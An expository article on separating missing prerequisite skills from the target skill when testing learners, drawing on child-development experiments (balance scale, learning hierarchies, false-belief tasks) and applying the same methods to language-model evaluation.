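# Controlling for missing prerequisite skills when testing whether a learner can perform a task

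## What a failed test leaves open

A test of one ability nearly always tests others too. To answer a question about numbers, a child must also hear the question, understand it, remember it and put an answer into words, and trouble with any of these can look just like trouble with numbers. Controlling for missing prerequisite skills means finding out what else a task requires, supplying or teaching it, and testing again. The methods come from experiments with children, and researchers now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

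A five-year-old is shown a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs on each arm and a pin holding the beam level. The experimenter has put four blocks on the first peg to the left and two blocks on the third peg to the right. When asked which side will go down when the pin comes out, the child says the left. The right side goes down because it has the greater torque, which is the number of blocks multiplied by their distance from the pivot. The torque is four on the left and six on the right. Five- and six-year-olds almost always attend to the weights and ignore the distances, according to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *The balance scale*. *The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children's Rule Learning* gives the same starting rule for children under eight.

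This answer could come from a child who does not know that distance matters, which is the natural explanation, or from one who knows it but did not look closely at the pegs, who thought the question was which side is heavier, or who had the right idea but could not multiply. Experimenters guard against some of these other causes. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) analysed a paper-and-pencil version of the task in which the experimenter explained that the pegs were evenly spaced and the blocks equally heavy, showed the children the pin, and went through three example problems. The researchers still dropped 26 of the 805 children, who had not understood the task or had left answers out.

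Some causes of failure are harder to foresee. *The Effect of Varying the Number of Irrelevant Attributes on Area Conservation* (Pasko, 1976) describes a study in which the psychologist Jacqueline Goodnow gave 500 boys in Hong Kong a task devised by Jean Piaget. She placed the same number of model buildings on two toy fields, scattered on one and packed together on the other, and asked whether both fields had the same amount of grass left for the cows. One group of boys aged eleven to thirteen did worst of all. They had taken a nature study course with textbooks in language too hard for them, and Goodnow concluded that the course had given them the impression that the obvious answer is usually wrong. If she was right, their low scores had little to do with whether they understood area.

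In *Cognitive Development*, a review of research on young children, Gelman (1978) objected to treating a single task as if it were the only test of a capacity. Researchers gave children of different ages one task, credited those who passed with the capacity and denied it to those who failed. This makes it easy to miss children who have the capacity but fail for another reason. One study she reviewed offered some evidence that children fail a test about amounts of liquid because they forget something about how things were at the start.

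### Skills, demands, competence and performance

The *target skill* is the ability that the tester wants to know whether the learner has or can learn. On the balance scale, it might be using weight and distance together. A *prerequisite skill* is another ability that the learner needs to show or acquire the target skill. *Prerequisite skills in cognitive testing* uses the term more narrowly, for discrete skills that traditional IQ tests require but do not explicitly test, and recommends new measures of such skills for young children and for older people at a low developmental level. Prerequisites that are steps in the task itself are *component skills*. For example, anyone who compares torques on the balance scale has to multiply the number of blocks by their distance. Understanding the experimenter's question is also a prerequisite, but it is not a component skill because it is not a step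 in working out which side falls.

A *task demand* is a difficulty that a test adds but that is not part of the target skill. Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate the idea with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetical. Turning the same sums into word problems changes the task demands, because the learner must now read and interpret a story. A test with fewer demands is therefore a purer test of the target skill and not necessarily a more lenient one.

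Hu and Frank admit that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand, and what counts as one depends on the tester's purpose. Multiplication is a nuisance if the tester wants to know whether a child grasps that distance can make up for weight, but it is a component skill if the target is the full torque rule, so the tester cannot simply discount it. Other demands come from the format. Hofman and colleagues compared the paper-and-pencil answers with those of 808 children who played the balance scale as an online game, with twenty seconds for each problem, feedback after every answer, and rewards and penalties that depended on speed. A model in which each child follows one of several distinct rules fitted the paper answers best. The best model for the online answers also took account of the size of the difference between the two sides. The online players included fewer older children,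 so the format may not fully explain the different results, but a researcher with only one of the two data sets would have reached a different account of how children think about the scale than a researcher with only the other.

*Competence* is what a learner is able to do, and *performance* is what the learner does on a given test. John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill built this distinction into a model of children's development in 1969. As Pasko describes it, one part of the model represents what the child could achieve in an ideal environment, and the other represents how the child takes in, stores, retrieves and uses information to produce an actual answer. Testers observe only performance and have to infer competence from it.

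### Three claims that people draw from a failure

A wrong answer can lead people to conclude that the learner does not perform the task now, that it lacks the ability, or that it could not learn the task. These claims need different evidence. The record supports the first more or less directly, at least for this version of the task. To establish the second, the tester has to rule out missing prerequisites and excessive demands. Nobody can establish the third without trying to teach the learner the task. Even then, a failed lesson is open to the same doubts as a failed test, since the learner may have lacked something the lesson required.

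Adults who fail a balance-scale test may still be able to learn the rule it tests. Hofman and colleagues note that many adults fail to use proportional reasoning on the balance scale. In *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam*, Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well (1986) recruited 22 university students who did not know the quantitative rule and asked them to work it out from a series of problems, predicting each time what the beam would do and explaining the prediction. All of the students saw early on that both weight and distance were relevant, and they tried various rules of thumb before they found the correct rule. A test on the first day would have correctly shown that these students lacked the rule, but it would have been almost worthless as evidence about whether they could learn it.

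*Showing* a skill and *acquiring* it also have different prerequisites. Hardiman's students had to keep track of what the beam had done on earlier problems to find the rule, but someone who already knows the rule can solve each problem without remembering the last. Conversely, a child may need fluent speech to explain a judgement to an experimenter but could have learned to make the judgement by playing on a seesaw. Many skills are needed for both. For example, a learner who cannot take in the distances at all can neither apply the torque rule nor discover it from examples.

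Flavell and Wohlwill made a related distinction between ways in which one ability can depend on another. Sometimes a child's later skill includes a simpler one as a necessary part, so the simpler skill always comes first. In other cases, one ability helps another develop without being part of it, so either may appear first. Help during a test may therefore do nothing for a learner who had trouble acquiring the skill. If someone never learned the rule because they had a poor memory for past outcomes, a written list of those outcomes during the test comes too late unless there is time to learn from it.

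### A multiplicative model

A little arithmetic makes the logic of these tests clearer. Suppose that success on a problem needs the target skill and one prerequisite, that the learner applies the target skill correctly with probability *a* and the prerequisite with probability *p*, and that the two are independent. The probability of success is then the product:

P(success) = *a* × *p*

A learner with *a* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5 succeeds 45% of the time, and so does a learner with *a* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9. A single unaided test cannot distinguish them, although the first mainly lacks the prerequisite and the second mainly lacks the skill being tested. If the tester supplies the prerequisite, *p* becomes 1, and the first learner's success rate rises to 90% while the second's rises only to 50%. Under the model's assumptions, the score with help estimates *a*, and the unaided score divided by the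 score with help estimates *p*.

On a test with fixed answer options, guessing raises all of these figures. The balance scale has three possible answers (left, right and balance), so a learner who guesses at random whenever either skill fails is right in a third of those cases.

| Learner | Unaided | Prerequisite supplied | Unaided, with guessing | Supplied, with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target skill 0.9, prerequisite 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
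| Target skill 0.5, prerequisite 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Target skill absent | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A learner without the target skill stays at the guessing rate with or without help on the prerequisite. The method relies on this difference between learners, since help should raise the score only for those who already have some of the target skill.

In real learners, the two skills may not be independent, for instance because the same children tend to have both. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of having both can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5, so independence matters little here, though it can matter more with other values. An average of 0.45 could also mean either that every child succeeds on 45% of the problems or that 45% of the children always succeed.

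The weakest assumption is that children who lack a skill will guess, because they often follow a wrong rule consistently. Hofman and colleagues set out the scores to expect from each rule. A child who considers only the number of blocks should get 0% on problems with equal weights at different distances, well below the guessing rate. The same child should get 100% on problems where the side with more blocks goes down despite a shorter distance. A child who knows that distance matters too, but not how to combine it with weight, has to guess on this second kind of problem and should get only 33%. A tester who used only problems of that kind would therefore rank the child who knows more below the child who knows less.

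Flavell and Wohlwill's own formula has the same core with one addition. Pasko gives it as:

P(+) = P<sub>a</sub> × P<sub>b</sub><sup>1−k</sup>

P(+) is the probability that a given child solves a given problem. P<sub>a</sub> is the probability that the required mental operation is working in that child. P<sub>b</sub> is the probability that the operation, if working, gets applied and produces the right result. It depends on the task, and falls with unfamiliar materials, irrelevant information or a heavy load on memory. The new element, *k*, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how firmly the child has established the operation. When *k* is 0, the formula is the plain product, and a child halfway to acquiring the operation (P<sub>a</sub> = 0.5) solves a task of medium difficulty (P<sub>b</sub> = 0.5) a quarter of the time. When *k* is 1, the exponent is zero, so the task term equals 1 and the difficulty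 of the task no longer matters. A child with P<sub>a</sub> = 1 and *k* = 0.5 would solve the same medium task about 71% of the time.

The exponent changes which learners a demanding test should affect most. Under the plain product, a demand lowers the strongest learners' chance of success the most, because their chance was highest to begin with. In Flavell and Wohlwill's version, it has no effect on children who lack the operation or have mastered it, but lowers the chance of those in between. A 1972 experiment by Brodzinsky, Jackson and Overton, which Pasko also reports, fits this fairly well. Children predicted how an arrangement of objects would look from other positions, either with the arrangement in view or with a screen in front of it, which removed a visual distraction. The screen helped the eight-year-olds and, to a lesser extent, the ten-year-olds, but had no effect on the six-year-olds.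 However, each condition had only twelve children of each age. Flavell and Wohlwill also found that their formula came reasonably close to the number of correct answers in an earlier study of 120 schoolchildren. This is weak support, because they chose the parameter values themselves, partly from what was already known about the order in which the abilities appear.

### Language models as learners

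A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, often many billions of them) so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. *Prompting* a model means giving it text, such as a question, which it continues by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Prompting does not change the parameters. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on examples of a task, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show an ability it already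 has.

Testers can partly measure the gap between a model's competence and its performance. Hu and Frank point out that a model's probabilities are the same whether a tester compares the probabilities of a few given answers or lets the model write its own. A correct answer may be the most probable of the given options and still rarely appear in what the model writes. A missing component skill may also prevent a model from acquiring an ability, as distinct from showing one it already has. If the model never produces a successful attempt, reinforcement learning has nothing to make more likely.

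There are two main remedies for both children and models. *Compensation* supplies the missing prerequisite, or removes the need for it, during the test. *Prerequisite training* teaches the missing skill first, and the tester then tests or teaches the target skill. Both kinds of help may assume or create the ability in question, a worry that Jan Smedslund turned into an argument about circularity. Training is especially hard to interpret. Gelman suggested that many studies in which children learned to pass Piaget's tests had revealed an existing capacity rather than created one, since children who improved after so little instruction must already have known something about quantity.

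## Finding out which skills a task requires

Both remedies depend on knowing what the task requires, because a tester can neither supply nor teach a prerequisite that nobody has noticed.

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Robert Gagné developed a way to list the skills that a task requires. The researcher starts with the task and asks what a learner must already be able to do to learn it from instructions alone. The researcher then asks the same question about each of those skills, working down to skills that the learners already have. Gagné called the resulting diagram a *learning hierarchy*.

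Gagné's textbook chapter *What Is Learned* gives the example of finding the difference between two lengths, one in eighths of an inch and the other in sixteenths. This skill has three immediate prerequisites. The learner must be able to multiply the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number (1/8 = 2/16), divide them by the same number (6/16 = 3/8), and subtract fractions that share a denominator (4/8 − 1/8 = 3/8). Each of these is a rule, and in his scheme rules depend on concepts, which depend on discriminations, or abilities to tell things apart. To learn that a gallon is four quarts, a child needs the concepts of a gallon, a quart and four. To learn what a dime is, the child must be able to tell silver from other colours and small round shapes from other shapes.

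Gagné's question is about learning, so some skills on the list may be unnecessary for someone who has already learned the final skill. The list can also be incomplete. For example, a pupil who knows all the simpler rules that make up long division can still forget which comes next. Two researchers who ask Gagné's question about the same task may well produce different hierarchies, so they need to check their hierarchies against data.

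### The inclusion test

If a lower skill is necessary for a higher one, everyone who has the higher skill also has the lower one. Suppose that 200 pupils answer one question on subtracting fractions with the same denominator (the lower skill) and one on subtracting fractions with different denominators (the higher skill). In truth, 100 pupils have both skills, 60 have only the lower one and 40 have neither. Pupils who have a skill get its question wrong 10% of the time, and pupils who lack it get the question right 10% of the time. The expected results, to the nearest whole pupil, are:

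| | Higher question right | Higher question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower question right | 87 | 61 |
| Lower question wrong | 13 | 39 |

Nobody in this class has the higher skill without the lower one, yet 13 pupils got the harder question right and the easier one wrong. Nine of them have both skills and slipped on the easier question. Most of the others have neither skill and got the harder one right by luck.

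Asking more questions reduces the problem. With two questions per skill and the same error rates, only about one pupil in the 200 would get both lower questions wrong and both higher questions right. The second question also helps measure the errors, because a pupil who gets one of two equivalent questions right and the other wrong has either slipped or guessed. In *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement* (1973), White and Clark derived a statistical test of the hypothesis that everyone with one skill also has another, and gave formulae for two and three questions per skill. In a thesis on how children come to understand momentum, Murray criticises Raven's earlier study of the subject partly because it used a single task for nearly every step. One badly chosen task could have changed the order Raven found.

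Gagné himself used a cruder check, which Phillips describes in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*. Gagné counted the learners who passed both skills or failed both, then divided that count by the sum of itself and the number who passed only the higher skill. He accepted the hierarchy if the ratio was at least 0.90. The ratio for the invented class above is 126/139, or 0.91, which is just above the threshold.

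Two unrelated skills can also meet this standard. Suppose that 90% of another 200 pupils pass each of two tests, and that the two results are independent. About 162 pupils pass both, two fail both and 18 pass only the supposedly higher skill. The ratio is 164/182, or 0.90. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which built a school science course on Gagné's ideas, added other ratios, but they do not solve this problem. Its "consistency ratio" is the share of those passing the higher skill who also pass the lower one. It is 0.87 for the first class, where the dependency is real, and 0.90 for the second, where there is none.

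Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, showed that the problem arises with real pupils. They divided whole-number addition into 33 skills, ordered them using Gagné's method and wrote three questions for each. They also made a second version of the test, which kept the lower half of the hierarchy before the upper half but shuffled the skills within each half. They gave each version to 111 children in grades three to six. Gagné's ratio for neighbouring skills averaged 0.97 in the original order and 0.96 in the shuffled one. One pair fell below 0.90 in the original order, and three did in the shuffled order. A child who has mastered both skills in a pair, or neither, counts in favour of the hierarchy whichever skill comes first. Phillips and Kane therefore considered both kinds of result inappropriate as evidence.

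### Whether the lower skill helps

Even after allowing for error, an empty cell would not prove that the lower skill helps anyone learn the higher one. Nearly everyone who can solve a quadratic equation can recite the alphabet, because schools teach the alphabet years earlier, but reciting it does not prepare anyone for algebra. Phillips and Kane similarly noted that the pattern of answers in their own data partly reflected the order in which teachers had taught addition.

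Murray distinguishes two kinds of hierarchy. In a *learning hierarchy*, the lower skill is logically necessary for learning the higher one, and learning it also makes the higher one easier to learn, which is called transfer. In a merely *logical* hierarchy, the lower skill is necessary but may not transfer. Test results can be evidence against necessity, but researchers have to teach the lower skill to find out whether it transfers.

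The psychologist Richard White proposed a strict way to identify a task's skill hierarchy, which Phillips describes. Researchers teach the skills in every possible order, each to a different group, and take the order that produces the best performance as the valid hierarchy. This requires six groups for three skills, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. For longer lists, White recommended returning to Gagné's design, in which learners work through a teaching programme and then take tests, but with a proper statistical test in place of the ratios. There may also be no single best order. When Phillips and Kane taught mathematics in seven different sequences, no sequence was best on all of achievement, retention, transfer and time.

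An easier experiment is to teach the missing skills to learners who have failed the final task. In 1969, Wiegand analysed a version of one of Piaget's tasks, in which a car rolls down a slope and pushes a block. The child has to work out how the distance the block moves depends on the car's height and weight and on the block's weight. Murray reports that 30 children who had failed this task and a related one were divided into three groups. Those who learned the lower skills they had been missing then readily solved both tasks. A demonstration had no significant effect, and taking the test of lower skills helped only children who already had the skills they needed. This is better evidence than any pattern of passes and failures, though the groups were small. It supports the list of lower skills as a whole but not each skill on it, since a useless skill could have gone unnoticed among useful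 ones.

### Estimating several skills at once

Most school questions require more than one skill, and a tester usually wants to know which one a pupil lacks. The *DINA model* is a common tool for this in educational testing. (The letters stand for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate".) The tester first makes a table showing which skills each question requires. The model then gives the probability of a correct answer as:

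P(correct) = (1 − *s*)<sup>η</sup> × *g*<sup>1−η</sup>

Here *s* is the probability that someone who has all the required skills slips, and *g* is the probability that someone who lacks at least one of them answers correctly. The Greek letter η (eta) is 1 if the learner has every required skill and 0 otherwise. Since any positive number to the power of zero is 1, only one of the two terms affects the result for each learner.

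For example, the question 3/4 − 3/8, with five answers to choose from, requires rewriting 3/4 as 6/8 and then subtracting fractions with the same denominator. If *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, a pupil with both skills has a probability of 0.9<sup>1</sup> × 0.2<sup>0</sup> = 0.9 of answering correctly. A pupil who lacks one or both skills has a probability of 0.9<sup>0</sup> × 0.2<sup>1</sup> = 0.2.

The tester can now use a pupil's answer to estimate whether the pupil has both skills. If half the class has both, a correct answer raises the probability that a particular pupil does from 50% to 82%, because 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. A wrong answer lowers it to 11%. A second correct answer, on another question that requires the same two skills, raises the 82% to 95%. To find out which skill a failing pupil lacks, the tester needs questions that require only one of the two. In practice, software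 uses the answers of many pupils to estimate how often pupils slip and guess, together with each pupil's skills.

All of this assumes that the tester's table is complete, but pupils may solve the problem in a way it doesn't list. Some who cannot rewrite fractions may know the decimals, work out that 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, and choose 3/8. Suppose that 30% of the pupils without the listed skills do this and get the answer right 90% of the time, while the rest guess among the five options. The success rate among pupils without the listed skills is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. The DINA model treats these successes as guesses. A guessing rate of 41% should make the tester suspicious, but if only a few pupils use decimals, the rate will look normal. A related model called DINO replaces the "and" with an "or", so that any one of the listed skills is enough. It can represent alternative methods,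 but only if the tester has thought of them.

Children also solve tasks in ways that a logical analysis misses. Speed is distance divided by time, so a researcher might list an understanding of both as prerequisites for comparing the speeds of two cars. Murray points out that a child may simply notice which car overtook the other. Raven had found that children came to understand momentum in an order based on Piagetian research rather than the order a logical analysis suggested. One explanation Murray reports is that a child who judges such things intuitively may not understand the component parts. Another is that Raven's logical hierarchy was poorly made, with steps that were too large.

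### Skills that IQ tests require but do not measure

The methods so far begin with a single task. A different approach is to look at an established test and ask what it requires of everyone who takes it. *Prerequisite skills in cognitive testing* does this for IQ tests and concentrates on skills that develop quickly in early childhood. The review places them between the simple skills in tests for infants and the combined skills in IQ tests:

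| Area | Tests for very young children | Prerequisite that neither kind of test measures separately | IQ tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding single words | Following three unrelated instructions | Verbal analogies |
| Movement | Motor milestones | Coordinating both hands and eyes to handle objects | Copying designs with blocks |
| Categories | Matching identical items | Sorting objects by where people usually keep them | Analogies and matrix puzzles |

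A child may see how the patterns in a matrix puzzle differ but not understand the instruction to find the missing one. Some tests labeled nonverbal still require the child to understand complex gestures or handle small cards. Children with Rett syndrome, a genetic condition that limits speech and hand movements, may be unable to do either.

The new tests that the review recommends could help decide whether a child is ready for an IQ test. They would have prerequisites of their own, so the review suggests keeping instructions simple and letting children answer by touching a screen or looking at a picture. It describes concept formation (working out which features make things belong together) as especially important. However, the review is theoretical and includes no experiments. Its list rests on research into child development and on professional judgement, and nobody has yet shown, for example,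 that children who cannot follow three unrelated instructions almost never succeed at verbal analogies.

### Lists of skills for language models

Researchers who test language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may contain thousands of questions with different requirements. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a method that its researchers developed with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València. The method scores each question from 0 to 5 on how much it requires of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and subject knowledge. A model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. The team scored 15 models this way.

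The scores show that many benchmarks do not isolate the skill they are meant to measure. For example, a test of logical reasoning may also depend heavily on specialised knowledge. The same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) also accounts for features that have little to do with the target skill: how long a question is, how unusual it is and how hard its answer is to guess.

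ADeLe predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which was better than traditional methods. The value of that accuracy depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves 80% of the problems, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues note that they made their predictions with separately trained programs, although in principle one could compare a model's profile directly with what the question requires. Accurate predictions show that the scores carry useful information about difficulty, but they don't show that a model needs each listed ability, any more than a high ratio did for Phillips and Kane's shuffled skills. GPT-4o assigned the scores by applying written criteria to the questions, so a high score for reasoning describes the question rather than how a given model solves it. A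 model that saw the answer in training may need very little reasoning. The scale for unusual questions is meant to catch such cases, but it relies only on what the question looks like.

ADeLe describes how much a task requires but not which skills build on which. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) maps these links for more than 1,300 skills. The skills come from an American framework for children under five and the Cambridge primary curriculum for older children, up to about age ten. A language model judged which skills were prerequisites for which, and how strongly on a scale from 1 to 5. To check the map, the researchers counted the links between school years. Far more links ran from earlier years to later ones than the reverse, as they should, but some were clearly wrong. For example, one made an English skill from a later year a prerequisite for a science skill from an earlier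 one. The check is also weak, because a link from an earlier year to a later one can still be wrong.

Kalyan and colleagues also trained small models of 135 million parameters on text about these skills, either year by year or with the years mixed together. Training year by year gave better results on later material but caused the model to forget earlier skills. It forgot most about physical development and digital literacy, the two areas with the fewest links to later skills. Perhaps later lessons give the model practice in their prerequisites, as the map would suggest, or perhaps the later material covered these two areas less. Physical development has few links because the curriculum for older children is academic, not because older children stop needing it. The researchers suggest using the map to test whether learning one skill improves another, which would test its links directly. Even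 links that are right for children may be wrong for a model that has no body and learned everything from text.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, built the prerequisites into their tasks so that they did not have to guess them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word into capitals, and chained them into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 copies of each saved at different points in pretraining, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Their *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* is that models learn skills in a stable order, and learn component skills no later than the tasks built from them.

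The models acquired the tasks in a similar order, with copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. This agreement depended on counting a task as acquired when a model reached a fixed level of accuracy. When the researchers instead used the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach that fraction early while still performing poorly on the task.

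The evidence that components come first is weaker. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report, the composite task appeared no earlier than its components, with ties counted as agreement. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The separate test of this skill used whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks used single words, so the separate test may have been harder than the step it was meant to represent. Other researchers have found models that use a skill inside a longer task but fail a separate test of it.

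A model may also solve a composite task without going through the listed steps. For instance, it could have learned "HELLO" and "BONJOUR" as a pair instead of translating the word and then capitalising it. Liu and colleagues cite Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found that language models solve some composite tasks step by step and others more directly. If a model uses the direct route, teaching it a missing component may not improve its performance on the composite task, and success on the composite task is not evidence that it has the component.

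## Supplying the missing skill during the test

The quickest way to check whether learners lack a particular prerequisite is compensation, which means changing the task so that it no longer needs the prerequisite and seeing whether they do better. A higher score is weak evidence on its own, because almost anyone does better on an easier test. The tester also needs to check that the same change gives much less help to learners who already have the prerequisite.

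Cole and Means (1981), in *Comparative Studies of How People Think*, call this comparison a group-by-task design. One example is William Rohwer's research on how children memorise pairs of words. A child studies pairs such as "cow" and "tie", then sees one word from each pair and has to supply the other. Older children usually remember more pairs. Rohwer thought this was because older children tend to connect the two words in a sentence or a mental picture, which he called *elaboration*, and younger children tend not to.

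To test this idea, the researcher makes a second version of the task that provides the connection. The child hears that the cow wore the tie, or sees a drawing of a cow wearing a tie. The researcher tests younger and older children on both versions. If elaboration explains the age difference, the younger children should do worse than the older ones on the plain list but just as well when given the connection. Sentences and drawings like these did help younger children greatly. The design works with any weaker and stronger group, including the small and large language models that Hu and Frank compared.

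Having two versions also helps to rule out differences between the groups that have nothing to do with the suspected skill. In a 1968 study by Cole, Gay and Glick, Americans and Kpelle people from Liberia judged how many dots had flashed up in front of them. The Americans used sophisticated equipment in a university laboratory. The Kpelle sat at the back of a dimly lit village shop, with people drinking beer at the front, and looked into a device made from a tin box and a set of goggles. In these conditions, the two groups did equally well with small numbers of dots, but the Americans were clearly better with large numbers. Without the result for small numbers, the shop or the goggles could have explained the difference. Cole and Means point out that poor eyesight could still be part of the explanation, since it may matter more when the dots are close together.

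### What a change in the gap means

Suppose that younger children remember 8 pairs out of 20 on the plain list and older children remember 16. The researcher then supplies the sentences. Here are three possible results:

| Result | Younger, plain list | Younger, with sentences | Older, plain list | Older, with sentences | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8, then 0 |
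| The gap narrows | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 8, then 4 |
| The gap stays | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8, then 8 |

If the gap closes and the older children do not improve, the result is what Rohwer's explanation predicts. It also makes poor motivation or unfamiliar materials an unlikely cause of the original gap, because these should have held the younger children back on both versions. However, the result points to elaboration only if the sentences changed nothing else, and a sentence about a cow in a tie might also make a bored six-year-old pay attention.

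A gap that narrows is harder to interpret. The younger children may not have made full use of the sentences, or they may also differ from the older children in some other way, such as how often they rehearse the words. Cole and Means add that the test conditions may have suited one group better than the other. If the gap stays the same, its cause may be unrelated to the sentences, although unequal conditions could also explain this result.

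Sometimes the help improves both groups. This may be because neither group normally elaborates, or because only some of the older children do. Rohwer considered the second explanation more likely if the two groups end up with the same score, for example 18 pairs each.

The size of the gap can also be misleading when both groups improve. In the multiplicative model, suppose that younger children apply the target skill correctly 40% of the time and older children 80%, and that both groups apply the prerequisite correctly half the time. Without help, they score 20% and 40%. With the prerequisite supplied, they score 40% and 80%, so the gap doubles from 20 points to 40 even though both groups lacked the prerequisite equally. The older children score twice as high as the younger children in both versions, so the ratio is a better guide here than the difference.

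A gap may also close only because the test is too easy. If the list had 16 pairs instead of 20, the older children in the first row of the table would have full marks on the plain list, and help could not raise their score. On a list of 30 pairs, the sentences might raise the younger children's score from 10 to 18 and the older children's from 20 to 28, leaving the gap at 10. Rohwer therefore recommended repeating the experiment and checking that the stronger group had room to improve. If the help consists of new instructions, the researcher should also check that the stronger group followed them.

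Supplying the missing skill seldom closes the gap completely. Scribner and Cole (1972) gave children in the second, fourth and sixth grades lists of words from four categories, and named the categories before the children studied the list and again before they recalled it. In one version, the children recalled the words in any order. In the other, the experimenter asked for one category at a time, such as all the food. If younger children remember less because they do not go through the categories in turn, the second version should have brought them level with the older children. Instead, it helped children of all ages, and the age groups still differed. The remaining difference could have come from attention, rehearsal, familiarity with the words or the way the children organised the list while studying. Cole and Means consider such results more common than the ideal one, because children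 of different ages usually differ in several ways at once.

Even when the gap closes, the researcher still has to find out whether the younger children were unable to elaborate or just didn't. Rohwer distinguished *prosthetic* help, which supplies the missing product (a ready-made sentence), from *catalytic* help, which only prompts the learner to produce it (an instruction to make up a sentence). If the instruction is enough, the children could already elaborate. If only the ready-made sentences work, they may lack the ability.

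The researcher can also try to remove the older children's advantage, perhaps by making them count aloud between pairs so that they can't invent sentences. They should then do about as badly as the younger children, whose own scores should drop little if they count aloud too. But counting aloud could also disrupt other ways of memorising, so this is best used to supplement the main experiment.

### Testing one age group

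When researchers want to know whether children of a certain age have an ability at all, they often leave out the older group. Gelman describes one such experiment, in which Markman and Siebert tested kindergartners and first graders who had failed one of Piaget's classification tasks. The experimenter showed the children a pile of red and blue blocks and asked half of them who would have more blocks to play with, someone who owned the blue blocks or someone who owned the blocks. This is the standard question, which young children tend to get wrong because they compare the blue blocks with the red ones. The other half heard the same question with "the pile of blocks" in place of "the blocks", and did much better.

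All of these children had failed the standard task, so the change of wording probably helped, but it is less clear what it helped them do. In a further experiment, children did as well on questions about collections, such as a pile, as on questions about single objects and their parts. They may therefore have treated the pile as one large object. That would show that they can compare a part with a whole, but not that they understand how one class includes another.

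A modified test can also give the wrong result because of the person running it. Mehler and Bever reported that two-year-olds could pass a simplified version of Piaget's number task. Gelman notes that when Hunt had several experimenters repeat the test, the one who expected two-year-olds to do well came closest to the original result.

### An easier false-belief task

The best-known dispute over an easier test concerns *false beliefs*. In the usual task, a child hears that Sally put her marble in one of two containers and went away, and that Anne then moved it to the other. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. From about age four, children point to where Sally left it. Younger children usually point to where it is now, as if they did not realise that Sally could be mistaken.

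Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, suggested that younger children understand Sally's mistake but cannot cope with two other demands of the task. The child has to hold back the tempting answer, the marble's real location, which takes *inhibitory control*. The child also has to understand the question, keep it in mind and produce an answer. Other researchers had already lowered the first demand by having Anne take the marble away, so that the child did not know where it was. Children of three and under then pointed to each container about equally often, which is better than being consistently wrong but is also what they would do if they were guessing.

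Setoh and colleagues lowered both demands. Toddlers listened to a picture-book story while sitting on the lap of a parent, who stayed quiet with closed eyes. In the story, Emma found an apple in one container, moved it to another and went outside to play. While she was gone, her brother Ethan found the apple and took it away. Emma came back hungry, and the experimenter showed the toddlers pictures of the two containers and asked where Emma would look for her apple.

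To make answering easier, the experimenter had asked two practice questions during the story. The child saw an apple and a banana and had to point to Emma's apple, then saw a frisbee and a ball and had to point to Emma's ball. These questions gave away nothing about what Emma believed, but they gave the toddlers practice at understanding "where" questions and at choosing between two pictures. In further experiments the researchers weakened the practice or left the apple in the story:

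| Where the apple was when Emma returned | Practice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Two questions, two pictures each | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Gone | Two questions, one picture each | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Gone | One question | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Gone | No questions | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| In the other container | Two questions, two pictures each | 7 of 32 (22%) |

If the toddlers in the first row had all been guessing, they would have done this well only about once in a thousand experiments. The scores in the next three rows are close enough to 50% that those toddlers may have been guessing. In the last row, the toddlers mostly pointed to the apple's real location, as young children do on the standard task. The researchers left out another 29 toddlers, 24 of whom did not point when asked, so the results apply to toddlers who could at least answer by pointing.

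The evidence that the toddlers needed this exact amount of practice is weaker. Setoh and colleagues concluded that toddlers of about 33 months needed two practice questions. But when each question came with two pictures, 12 of 16 were right after two practice questions and 10 of 16 were right after one. The evidence is stronger for the younger half, aged about 30 months, of whom 13 of 16 succeeded when the practice questions had two pictures and 6 of 16 when they had one.

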